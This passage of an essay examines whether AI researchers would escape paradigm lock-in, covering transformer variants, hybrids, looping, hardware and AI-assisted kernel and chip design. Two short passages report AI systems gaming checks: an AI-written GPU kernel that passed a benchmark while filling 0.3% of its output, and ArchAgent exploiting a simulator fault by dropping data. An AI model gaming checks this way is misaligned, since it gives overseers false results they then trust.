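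Much of that longer wait was for data and hardware, and had little to do with researchers' habits. AlexNet needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected before 2009, and graphics chips fast and cheap enough to train on them. The blog post *Where will machine learning go after transformers on GPU?* argues that growth in the power of those chips made the breakthrough a matter of time. This slightly overstates the role of chips, because people also had to collect the photographs and keep working on an unfashionable method. But even thousands of tireless automated researchers in 1995 would have had to wait for better chips.

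Adoption was also quick because others could check the results cheaply. AlexNet trained in about a week on two consumer graphics cards. Another blog post, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds Chu and Evans's thesis plausible but makes an exception for tools that a small laboratory can validate, such as deep learning. That exception may no longer cover architectures for the largest models. If only a few companies can run a convincing test and they keep the results secret, the next change could spread more slowly than the last few.

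Another weakness of the record is that it includes only ideas that were eventually accepted, as do the studies of Darwin and plate tectonics. If the field abandoned a good architecture in 1995 and never returned to it, that architecture has no date of majority use, so it doesn't appear in the table.

### Which delays would AI researchers share?

Automation removes concerns about career and reputation more completely than any other human obstacle to changing paradigm. An AI system has no professorship to win, no famous result to defend, and no reason to defer to eminent scientists unless it learned to do so in training. Early adopters in geology seem to have needed job security, and an AI system is like a geologist with a permanent post. However, its developer could accidentally recreate career pressure by rewarding it whenever an experiment succeeds, because it may then learn to choose experiments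 that are likely to succeed.

The effects of training are harder to escape. Human scientists keep returning to papers from just before their own first publication, and language models learn from text in which the transformer is now the normal way to build a language model. Companies can replace a model within months, while a generation of scientists takes decades to retire, so the generational change Planck described would happen much faster if each new generation of models learned something different. But if successive models learn from mostly the same literature, they may inherit the same preferences.

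A field can change when new people join, even if no one leaves. Sobchuk and Beheim studied 23,162 novels from 1850 to 1940 and found that new authors starting out contributed almost twice as much to changes in subject matter as old authors stopping. Fiction is only distantly comparable to AI research, but a company can also add AI researchers with unusual training without changing its existing ones.

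Funding remains an obstacle to changing paradigm when AIs do the research. A Canadian programme that Hinton led from 2004 helped neural-network research survive its unpopular years. Automated researchers need chips rather than salaries, so whoever allocates the chips decides which unpopular ideas continue to be studied.

Attention is the least certain case. An AI system can read every paper in its field, so it doesn't need Chu and Evans's shortcut to decide what to read. It still has to decide what to test, and when experiments are expensive it may favour ideas that resemble past successes. Automation could also give people more to read. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes a study of more than 40 million papers in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, though some of that gap may exist because productive scientists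 adopt AI sooner. If AI researchers multiply the number of papers and proposals, the people who still set priorities can read only a smaller share of them, and will have more reason to favour the ones that look familiar.

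## How firmly the transformer holds its place

If researchers favour proposals that look familiar, the transformer could stay dominant for reasons unrelated to its quality. But engineers have rebuilt much of the 2017 design, and whether the result is still the same architecture depends on which of the four grades of change count.

### What has changed since 2017

Most of the changes are to components. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its test models from parts that are now standard. They encode position by rotating the queries and keys, whereas the 2017 model added a vector. Groups of queries share keys and values, which saves memory. Each layer replaces the single feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, which is a set of smaller feed-forward networks and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so a model with 20 billion weights may use only 2 billion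 for any one token. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M2 among the model families that work this way.

People disagree about how much such changes matter. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist who wrote a popular guide to the transformer's code, reviewed the architecture's first five years for a student talk. Rush told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that nothing important in the core structure had changed and that code from 2017 still looked much like current code.

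Hybrids have since reached large published models, but no leading published model has dropped attention altogether. Developers have also added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to training, which produced today's reasoning models, but they still normally freeze the weights before release. If mixture of experts and hybrids both count as major changes, published designs have had two in nine years, a turnover rate μ of about 0.2 a year.

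### Replacing a growing memory with a fixed one

A transformer generating text stores the keys and values of all the tokens so far. If an attention head uses keys and values of 128 numbers each, it stores 256 numbers per token. After 100,000 tokens, it holds 25.6 million numbers and has to compare each new query with 100,000 keys.

Linear attention avoids this by dropping the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of vᵢ(kᵢ·q) over all earlier tokens, which equals (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. The bracket doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total S and discard the separate keys and values:

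Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

S is a 128 × 128 table of 16,384 numbers, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The work per token also stays constant.

The disadvantage is worse recall. Only 128 directions can be at right angles to one another in a space of 128 dimensions, so S can hold at most 128 associations before later ones blur earlier ones.

Updating a fact is also a problem. Suppose a text gives a meeting time as 3 and later moves it to 5, and the layer files both under the same key. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers show the point.) Plain linear attention adds the two entries, so a query returns 8. DeltaNet, a refinement of linear attention, first looks up what S already holds under the key and writes only the difference:

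Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

With β = 1, the stored value goes from 3 to 3 + (5 − 3) = 5. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the old table at every step by a factor α that depends on the current token. If α stayed at 0.99, an entry would fade to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) explains that this decay makes the layer focus on recent text and lose earlier text.

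State-space layers, including those in the Mamba family, come from a different tradition but do much the same thing. They update a state by hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and read it out as Cₜhₜ. In Mamba, the current token influences how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much new information it writes. In Mamba-2, Aₜ is effectively a single number for each part of the layer, and the formula becomes linear attention with decay, where B is the key, x the value and C the query.

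Hybrids use these layers for most of the network and keep some full-attention layers for exact lookup. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which proposes a variant of Gated DeltaNet, gives the limited capacity of a fixed state as the reason for mixing the two. It uses three linear layers for every full-attention layer. In a 48-layer model, only 12 layers then have a memory that grows with the text, so long texts need roughly a quarter of the storage they would need with full attention in every layer.

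NVIDIA has published some of the largest hybrids. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that combines Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers and uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token. The smaller Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion weights and accepts up to a million tokens, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on it. NVIDIA published two more Mamba-transformer hybrids in October, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Two Chinese models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, use relatives of DeltaNet in the same three-to-one ratio as FG²-GDN. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't tell how common hybrids are among them.

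The case for hybrids rests more on efficiency than on quality. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares DeltaNet with ordinary attention in small models of four widths. It measures quality by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 at width 128, 2.55 at 256 and 1.12 at 512, but higher by 0.10 at 1,024. DeltaNet was still faster on texts of 2,048 tokens or more. Testing only the narrow models would have made it look like a much better replacement for attention than it was at width 1,024.

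Average loss can also hide real gains. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, found it too coarse for comparing hybrids with transformers. Its hybrids had a particular advantage on "open-class" tokens, the nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of a sentence's content.

Much current research takes some full attention for granted. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three kinds of recurrent layer in models with 31.6 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens. All three models have identical attention layers in the same positions. This kind of experiment can show which recurrent layer works best alongside attention, but not whether a model could do without attention.

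### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer keeps attention but runs the same layers more than once for each token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example. A token's vector passes through 22 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and then through the same 22 again before the model predicts the next token. The model stores the weights of only 22 blocks but does as much computation as a model with 44 separate blocks. It also needs as much memory for keys and values, because the vectors are different on each pass.

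The idea dates from 2018, but three recent models show how its use has changed.

| Model | Released | Weights | Loops | Blocks run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training | 132 |
| Ouro (larger version) | October 2025 | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie (larger version) | July 2026 | 20 billion, 2 billion used per token | 2 | 54 |

Huginn has two blocks at the start, four in the middle that loop, and two at the end. Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could later choose how much computation to use. According to Raschka, its score on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance in mathematics and programming kept improving with more.

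Loop counts fell mainly because developers began comparing looped models with transformers that use the same amount of computation, which is a harder test than comparing models with the same number of weights. Size alone doesn't explain the fall, since Ouro is smaller than Huginn. Much of the earlier work treated looping as a way to get more out of a given number of weights, and it does that well. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a looped model with 770 million weights that matched a transformer with 1.3 billion on the same data. But a model that loops four times needs about four times the computation, which a developer could spend on a larger model instead. Gao and colleagues argue that Ouro should therefore be compared with a transformer of about 10.4 billion weights, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The figure for Huginn is too high, because only half of its blocks repeat, but the general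 point is right.

By this standard, extra loops quickly stop paying. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) models a network that runs its looped part R times as if it had this many weights:

N + κ₁N_loop(1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)),

where N is the actual number of weights, N_loop the number in the looped part, and κ₁ and κ₂ are constants fitted to experiments. If κ₂ were 1, the second run would give 63% of all the benefit that looping could ever bring, the third 23% and the fourth 9%. Each run costs the same.

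Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to outperform the ordinary transformer with the same training time. They started from a 48-layer design, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. This freed enough memory to process twice as many examples at once, which made training more efficient, and they used the time saved to train a somewhat larger model. The resulting model does about 42% more nominal computation per token than the ordinary transformer but takes the same time to train. It trailed the transformer for the first 600 billion tokens, then led until the comparison ended at 800 billion. Matching by time makes sense for a company that pays for chips by the hour, but it also means that part of Loopie's advantage comes from the memory limits of particular chips and might shrink on others.

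Models may benefit from more than two loops. He et al. found that the vectors in a looped mixture-of-experts model grow with every pass until training becomes unstable, and that the router keeps choosing the same experts, so later passes add little. They scaled down each layer's update, fed the original input back in at every pass, carried earlier attention outputs forward and gave each pass its own router. With these changes, their 700-million-weight model did best with five loops at nearly equal computation. Perplexity fell from 18.36 without looping to 16.54, though average accuracy on other tasks rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%.

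Raschka also reports a September 2026 study called SMELT, which estimates that a two-loop design reaches the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training computation. A large developer might pass up a saving of that size if it had to rebuild its software, but looping reuses existing layers and takes comparatively little work to adopt. A news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping remains unconfirmed.

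### Merit or lock-in?

Llion Jones, one of the eight researchers behind the 2017 paper, is among the best-known advocates of the lock-in reading. Jones, who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, told a conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and would spend much less time on them. He argued that money and competition push researchers towards safe variations on one design, and compared this to the adjustments they were still making to recurrent networks just before the transformer made that work obsolete. Sakana has proposed an alternative, the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the timing of activity among artificial neurons carries information. The company first demonstrated it on small tasks such as mazes and image classification, so those results are weak evidence of how it would perform as a large language model.

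By 2026 the largest companies were looking for a successor too. Noam Shazeer, another of the eight, left Google in June to lead architecture research at OpenAI, according to the Chinese news report *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (Huxiu, 2026). It describes a growing industry view that the next generation can't just be a larger transformer, partly because transformers are poor at maintaining a changing internal state. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs.

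In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Altman's bet and argues that the transformer's worst weaknesses are mathematical, so better engineering can't remove them. One example is a proof that exact attention needs computation that grows with the square of the text's length, assuming a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty. The proof is a good reason to want an architecture that needs less computation, but it doesn't show that such an architecture would work as well. The recall problem of fixed-size states suggests that some of the transformer's extra computation is useful.

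The case that the transformer holds its place on merit starts with a long list of failed alternatives. The writer Gwern catalogued dozens of attempts to make attention more efficient by compressing the past, approximating the calculation or looking at only some of the tokens. As of mid-2023, Gwern judged that the standard transformer remained surprisingly competitive and that none of the variants had displaced it in more than a few niches. Gwern also cites a 2021 study that retested many proposed modifications and found smaller gains than their inventors had reported, perhaps because the inventors had tuned their own designs more carefully.

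The survey is out of date, since it predates the large hybrids, and it doesn't settle the matter even for its own period. Gwern points out that programmers can optimise standard attention heavily for existing hardware, which lets it handle much longer texts. Someone who favours the merit reading could say that a design that is easy to optimise is a better design, while someone who favours lock-in could reply that programmers never put as much work into optimising the rivals.

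The spread of mixture-of-experts and hybrid models is evidence against a strong version of lock-in. Companies do change their models when the savings are clear and they can keep much of the old design. This spread provides less evidence about designs that would require them to start again, where lock-in would do the most damage.

To separate the two readings, researchers would need to tune a rival as much as the transformer and see whether the gap closes. Suppose a new design needs 10% more computation than a transformer to reach the same loss, and researchers then run 200 more experiments on each. If the gap falls to 2% and is still shrinking, the rival had probably been tuned too little. If it stays at 10%, the transformer is probably better, at least at that size. The test would have to cover several sizes, because results from small models can be misleading in either direction. DeltaNet's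 lead disappeared as models got wider, while Raschka describes a looped design that lost to an ordinary transformer at 135 million weights and caught up in larger models. Even matching the size of two models takes judgement. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the Mamba-2 version was 5% to 8% larger than full attention so that its state would have enough capacity.

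Work by He and colleagues on looping is a small example of neglect. Others had concluded that two loops were best, and a few targeted fixes raised the number to five. But the fixes improved a variant of the transformer, and that variant already benefits from most of the transformer's tools.

Company records would help as well. If a laboratory dropped a rival architecture because it made more mistakes with the same number of operations, that supports the view that transformers lead on merit. Dropping a rival that made fewer mistakes but ran slowly on software written for transformers would support lock-in. Companies rarely publish such records, but fields with different needs offer some public evidence. Evo 2, a 2025 DNA model that reads up to a million letters at a time, relies largely on convolutions with a little attention, so researchers do adopt other designs where inputs are very long.

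On present evidence, merit explains better than lock-in why language models keep some attention, because fixed-size states have a known weakness in exact recall. It is still unknown whether a completely different design could do better with comparable investment.

### The wager over "Transformer-like"

Rush has a bet on this question with Jonathan Frankle, another computer scientist. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side after seeing promising results from S4, an early state-space model.

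In October 2022 Rush already expected to lose his bet with Frankle. He told Potts that training a very large model requires years of planning, so companies avoid big changes even if a better design exists. Chip designers then build the transformer into hardware, which makes alternatives harder to explore. Rush said the bet was partly about the sociology of science. Frankle could win because of lock-in, so a win would be poor evidence that the transformer is the best design.

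Forecasters expect Frankle to win, with varying confidence. A Metaculus question opened in 2024 covers whether transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. In November 2025, its 19 forecasters put the probability at 98%, up from 90% that February. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager itself, gave Frankle a 64% chance. They had little to gain from correcting a price that would settle months later, but they also had more room to disagree about what counted as a transformer. One asked whether hybrids count. Another asked about mixture of experts, and a trader who had talked to Rush relayed his answer that a mixture of transformer experts is still a transformer.

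Other markets distinguish transformers from new architectures differently. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture, provided the model is also competitive and much better in some important respect. It stood at 28% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, which doesn't count a hybrid as displacing transformers, stood at 15% in April 2026. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model as a transformer if it moves most of its information between tokens through attention, including linear attention.

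Suppose the best language model on 1 January has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention. It could qualify as a new architecture under the rules of the "significant advancement" market but would still be a transformer under the other two. If its developers replaced the DeltaNet layers with Mamba-2, it would no longer be clear how to classify the model under the AGI market's definition, even though the two kinds of layer use closely related formulas. Rush and Frankle could agree on a definition and still lack the facts to apply it, because the companies with the strongest models keep their architectures secret.

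## Chips and software that favour the existing architecture

Standard attention runs fast partly because programmers have spent years fitting it to existing chips. A rival architecture starts without that work and may also need operations the chips do badly. The usual name for this problem comes from Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

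### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main example is the neural network. The central processing units (CPUs) of the 1980s and 1990s could run almost any program but were slow at multiplying large matrices, which made networks with many layers impractical. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

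Neural networks now have the same kind of advantage. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, describe a feedback loop in which chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms spread, and designers then specialise the next chips for them. This is a case of increasing returns. They also present the opposing view, that neural networks won fairly because they kept improving as computing power grew. Both may be right, since a good design can also have had an unfair head start.

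### Why fewer operations can take longer

Modern AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA's A100, a widely used GPU from 2020, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers, but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At peak speed, an architecture that needs 312 trillion operations, all of them in 16-bit matrix multiplication, would take one second. A rival that needs a third as many operations, but can't use the special circuits and runs in 32-bit arithmetic, would take more than five seconds.

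Moving data also takes time. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, while adding them takes 17 million. With 16-bit numbers, each task moves about 100 megabytes between the chip and its memory. If memory can deliver 1.5 trillion bytes a second, moving the data takes 67 microseconds, while the A100 needs at least 440 microseconds to do the multiplication. The addition therefore takes about 8,000 times fewer operations but is less than seven times faster.

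*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) gives a real example. Each update to a model's 14.7 billion weights during training requires little arithmetic but moves 88 gigabytes of data. At 1.5 trillion bytes a second, the update should take 59 milliseconds, and it took 56.

Programmers have adapted some rival architectures to the chips. Linear attention updates its table S one token at a time, and each update depends on the one before, so running the updates in sequence would leave most of a GPU idle. Programmers instead rearrange the calculation so that the GPU handles a chunk of tokens at once, mostly through matrix multiplication.

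Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, were harder to adapt. Hooker cites a 2019 paper reporting that they ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Capsule networks may not have been a better design, but the slow speeds made that harder to test.

Even moving an existing design to another chip can be difficult. In 2023, Fraser Mince, Hooker and three colleagues tested how well functions from the main machine-learning frameworks worked on different types of chip. They found that a framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions, and that some of those that still worked became too slow to be useful. The software has changed since then, so the exact figure may be out of date.

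Some of these obstacles take longer to remove than others. A kernel is a small low-level program that carries out one operation on a chip, and an expert may need weeks or months to write a fast one. Compilers, which translate general code into instructions for a particular chip, and libraries of ready-made kernels take years to mature. According to 2019 figures that Hooker cites, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and a company then has to manufacture and install it.

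### Kernels

AI agents can already write fast kernels for familiar hardware. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on six language models on 99 kernels for Arm CPUs. Each agent could compile, test or inspect its code up to 40 times per kernel. On an established instruction set, the best agents beat three of the four collections of expert code.

| Existing code | Best agent's speed (expert code = 1) |
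|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for neural networks on phones | 2.74 |
| llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models | 1.95 |
| SIMD Loops, a collection of Arm example programs | 1.56 |
| KleidiAI, kernels that Arm's engineers tuned by hand | 0.70 |

The agents made the largest gains on code that experts had optimised least. In llama.cpp, the expert code for rescaling vectors was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the typical agent made the expert code six times faster. The expert code for compressed matrix multiplication was already 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents reached 57% to 69% of the expert code's speed. *AdaExplore* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GPUs. Its best kernel for rescaling vectors ran 1.75 times as fast as expert code, but its best kernel for a common form of attention was 6.5 times slower than expert code.

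Agents that can write GPU kernels should help rival architectures, because experts have spent little time on those architectures' operations. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that agents and people developed together for NVIDIA's B200 GPU. Across five tasks, the kernels ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the baseline from FlashInfer, a kernel library. One of the main improvements was a chunked version of Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer that several hybrid models use. Agents working without human help produced slower kernels.

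People may be able to help agents without writing code. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote B200 kernels without any hand-written GPU code, starting from a plain version of each calculation and reusable optimisation advice. They used about 1.9 billion tokens, which would cost about $3,800 at an illustrative price of $2 per million. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), five models working on 26 B200 tasks wrote correct kernels 93.1% of the time on their own and 98.5% of the time with experts' design notes. The notes also raised their performance score from 1.46 to 1.95. The inventor of a new architecture might be able to write such notes even if they couldn't write the kernels.

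Agents have more trouble with unfamiliar instructions. Arm's SME2 extension adds storage for whole tiles of a matrix, so programmers have to organise their code differently. On six KleidiAI kernels, GLM-5.3 reached 46% of expert speed with the older instructions but only 21% with SME2, while Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 44% to 56%. One of the weaker models wrote slower code when it could use SME2 than when Huang and colleagues restricted it to the oldest instructions. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5 also kept using old patterns when new GPUs added instructions, probably because its training data contained few examples. For now, agents are better at fitting a new architecture to an existing chip than at making full use of a new one.

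Fast kernels also have to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct GPU kernels for 91.1% of 56 problems and beat the fastest standard version on 22 of them. One kernel appeared to run 283 times as fast as the standard version, but it had filled in only 0.3% of its output. It passed the benchmark's check because the correct answers were so close to zero that an almost empty output fell within the permitted error. A mistake like this could make an architecture look far better than it is. They investigated the kernel only because such a large speed-up was physically impossible. For two days, they treated another faulty kernel, with a more believable speed-up of 1.74 times, as their best result. They have since proposed stricter checks that would detect both.

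A missing kernel should therefore soon stop being a good reason to reject an architecture, at least on chips that agents can program well. This would remove much of the difficulty of switching to hybrids, or to attention replacements that still rely on matrix multiplication.

### Compilers and libraries

Researchers who try hundreds of designs don't want to commission new kernels for each one, so they rely on compilers. Huang and colleagues found that on Arm CPUs, an ordinary compiler's automatic optimisation reached at most 47% of the speed of expert-written code. Kernels written by AI agents ran 2.4 to 19.8 times as fast as the compiler's. When they barred one model from using the chip's special instructions directly, so that it had to depend on the compiler, its score fell from 1.07 to 0.30.

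If kernels become easy enough to write, a new architecture may not need a mature compiler. Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write 18 kernels for the exact matrix sizes in two small language models, and put them into llama.cpp. The models then processed prompts 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and generated text 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. A human team would rarely write kernels for one model on one chip, because the work would be out of date as soon as either changed.

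The programming language matters even when an AI writes the code. Agarwal and colleagues asked a small model to write kernels in both CUDA, NVIDIA's standard language for GPUs, and Triton, which handles more of the details automatically. The model solved none of the problems in CUDA and 10.7% in Triton. Stronger models need less help, but they would also be at a disadvantage on a new type of chip without a convenient language.

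Writing the missing functions that Mince and colleagues found looks like a good task for AI. An agent can test its version of a function against one that already works on another chip, so it doesn't need a person to check its work. A complete compiler is harder to check because it has to work for programs that nobody has written yet. Automation will probably shorten this work from years to months, but the evidence is weaker than it is for kernels.

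### Designing chips

AI can also speed up chip design. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) argues that human designers explore too few of the possible designs. A processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about 10³⁶ possible versions. Companies test thousands of settings, but they seriously consider perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs for each generation of chips.

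Sankaralingam, who works at NVIDIA, thinks this has already led companies to overlook better chips. A language model first processes a prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates its answer, which depends more on memory speed. Chips specialised for each stage could have handled 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, but for years every major company used the same design for both. Sankaralingam proposes that AI systems generate and test thousands of designs a week, which could cut the design stage from more than ten months to less than ten weeks.

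Sankaralingam ran an AI system 165 times on problems from published chip research, with the solutions removed. It proposed a workable mechanism 95% of the time and the published one 32% of the time. The 32% figure is hard to interpret because the model may have seen some of the papers in training. Sankaralingam also makes the bold prediction that chip research by people alone will be obsolete within two years, but this applies only to design.

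In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested automated design on one part of a processor, the cache replacement policy. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds data the processor may need again, and the policy decides what to discard when it is full. Their system uses language models to rewrite the policy's code, runs each version in a simulator and builds on the best ones. In two days it found a policy that improved speed by 5.3% over the best earlier one on traces of Google's workloads. On an older, heavily studied set of test programs, it gained 0.9% in 18 days. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this was three to five times faster than people had developed earlier policies.

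ArchAgent also exploited a fault in the simulator, which didn't check whether programs still gave the right answers. One policy appeared to beat the best human design by 3% to 4% because it dropped some data on the way to memory. People had to find this problem and confirm that the successful policies were practical to build.

In November 2026, the start-up Architect Labs went much further and presented a complete CPU designed by AI agents. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes how the chip breaks a program into a network of small steps and can carry them out in any order, many at once. The agents worked on everything from the instruction set and compiler to the final layout for the factory. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. Frostbite's performance per watt was 4.59 times that of a conventional core over all 25 programs.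 Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) reports that it was 3.83 times as high on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, which implies that it was about six times as high on the other ten.

These results come from tests done before the chip was manufactured. The conventional core also runs instructions in program order, while the fastest CPUs reorder them, so Frostbite's lead over those CPUs could be quite different. Still, Frostbite is good evidence that AI agents can depart from an established chip design as well as refine it.

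AI systems are also helping to design AI chips. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that the company's system designed and checked in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. Redwood runs on a reprogrammable chip and has not yet been manufactured as a chip of its own. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took their Jalapeño chip from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's models. That is about half the usual time, according to *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026).

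### Making and replacing chips

Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, package, test and install. If AI cut the design stage to two months, making it nine times faster, the total would fall from 30 months to 14, so the chip would arrive only about twice as fast.

A factory that makes GPUs can also make chips for an architecture other than the transformer if a customer supplies the design and pays for the production slots. But those slots are scarce, and the customer has to order them before anyone knows how well the new architecture works in a large model.

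Companies also have to use the chips they already own. If a company keeps its chips for five years and its total stock stays constant, a new type can make up only a fifth of the stock after one year. If the stock doubles every year, the new type could make up half. Rapid growth therefore makes old chips less of an obstacle to switching, provided companies are willing to spend most of their new money on the new type.

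The more specialised existing chips are, the more they hinder a change of architecture. GPUs and TPUs favour matrix multiplication, which transformers, hybrids and convolutional networks all use. Jalapeño is more specialised, as OpenAI and Broadcom built it for inference, which means running finished language models. They plan to deploy it over several generations. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced an even more specialised chip, Sohu, which can run transformers but not state-space models.

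A company that used chips like these for inference could still test a new architecture on GPUs. But if the finished model couldn't run on the inference chips, the company would lose much of what it had spent on them, so a modest improvement in architecture might not be worth adopting.

Faster architectural change might eventually discourage such specialisation. Hooker notes that a chip makes financial sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. At a turnover rate μ of 0.2 a year, a major change comes about every five years, so a specialised chip can pay for itself. If μ rose to 1, several changes could come within the life of one chip, and buyers would have more reason to prefer programmable ones. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg recommend making chips more programmable now, in case the next breakthrough needs something other than matrix multiplication.

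### Will AI tools strengthen the transformer's lead?

AI agents can optimise both transformers and rival architectures. If companies assign most of their agents to the models they already sell, the transformer could pull further ahead.

This is less of a worry than it seems for kernels on mature GPUs, because little is left to improve. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much running time AI-written kernels could affect. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the saving is s(1 − 1/σ) of the total. In a transformer with 70 billion weights, 86% of the time went on operations that existing libraries already handled about as well as possible. Agents had a realistic chance of improving operations that took up another 9%, and the likely saving was 1.3% of the total. For a recommendation model, which used less well-tuned operations, the likely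 saving was 8.6%.

A new architecture could gain much more. If it spent 60% of its running time in untuned kernels and agents made those kernels three times as fast, its running time would fall by 40%. Tuning by agents therefore tends to narrow the gap between a well-tuned design and a neglected one, as long as someone assigns agents to the neglected one.

That condition may not hold. Huang and colleagues note that OpenAI already uses its models to rewrite the kernels in its products. Transformers also have more room for improvement on newer or less common hardware, as the faster prompt processing on Arm CPUs shows.

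The objection is stronger for chips. AI agents design for the programs they are given, and Frostbite's lead was much larger on the programs its agents could use for tuning. Sankaralingam's proposed system would learn from records of how customers use existing chips, and for AI chips those records would mostly be of transformers. OpenAI is already using its models to improve Jalapeño's circuits and AMD's designs. Automated design could therefore produce better transformer chips every year while making it more expensive to switch to another architecture. To avoid this, a company could include a few promising rival architectures among the test programs and accept a chip that runs today's models slightly less efficiently.

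## The cost of proving a new architecture at full scale

A company that wants its next chip to suit a few promising rivals to the transformer must first identify them. Researchers normally start with small models because they are cheap to train, but the design that performs best in small models may not perform best in large ones.

### When scaling curves cross

Researchers usually compare architectures by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls as training compute increases, but it stays above a floor greater than zero because no model can predict text perfectly. The part above that floor tends to shrink by a roughly constant percentage each time compute grows tenfold. A graph of loss against compute is called a scaling curve, and the curves of two architectures can differ in height and steepness.

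Suppose an established architecture's loss starts 4.00 above the floor, and that gap shrinks by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. A new architecture's loss starts 5.00 above the floor, but its gap shrinks by 15%.

| Training compute (smallest test = 1) | Established design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
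| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.89 |

The curves cross at about 8,000 units of compute, so a laboratory whose largest test uses 1,000 units would find the new design worse in every test. At a million units, however, the established design would need almost 14 times as much compute to match the new one.

A careful researcher would notice the gap closing and extend both curves. This is much cheaper than a full-scale test, but small errors can shift the predicted crossing point a lot. If the new design improved by 13% per step instead of 15%, the curves would not cross until nearly 4 million. Poor tuning at one or two sizes could cause an error like that, and a curve may also bend beyond the tested range.

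Which of two architectures performs better can change with scale. The ranking of vision transformers and convolutional networks reversed with more training images, and that of DeltaNet and ordinary attention reversed in wider models.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

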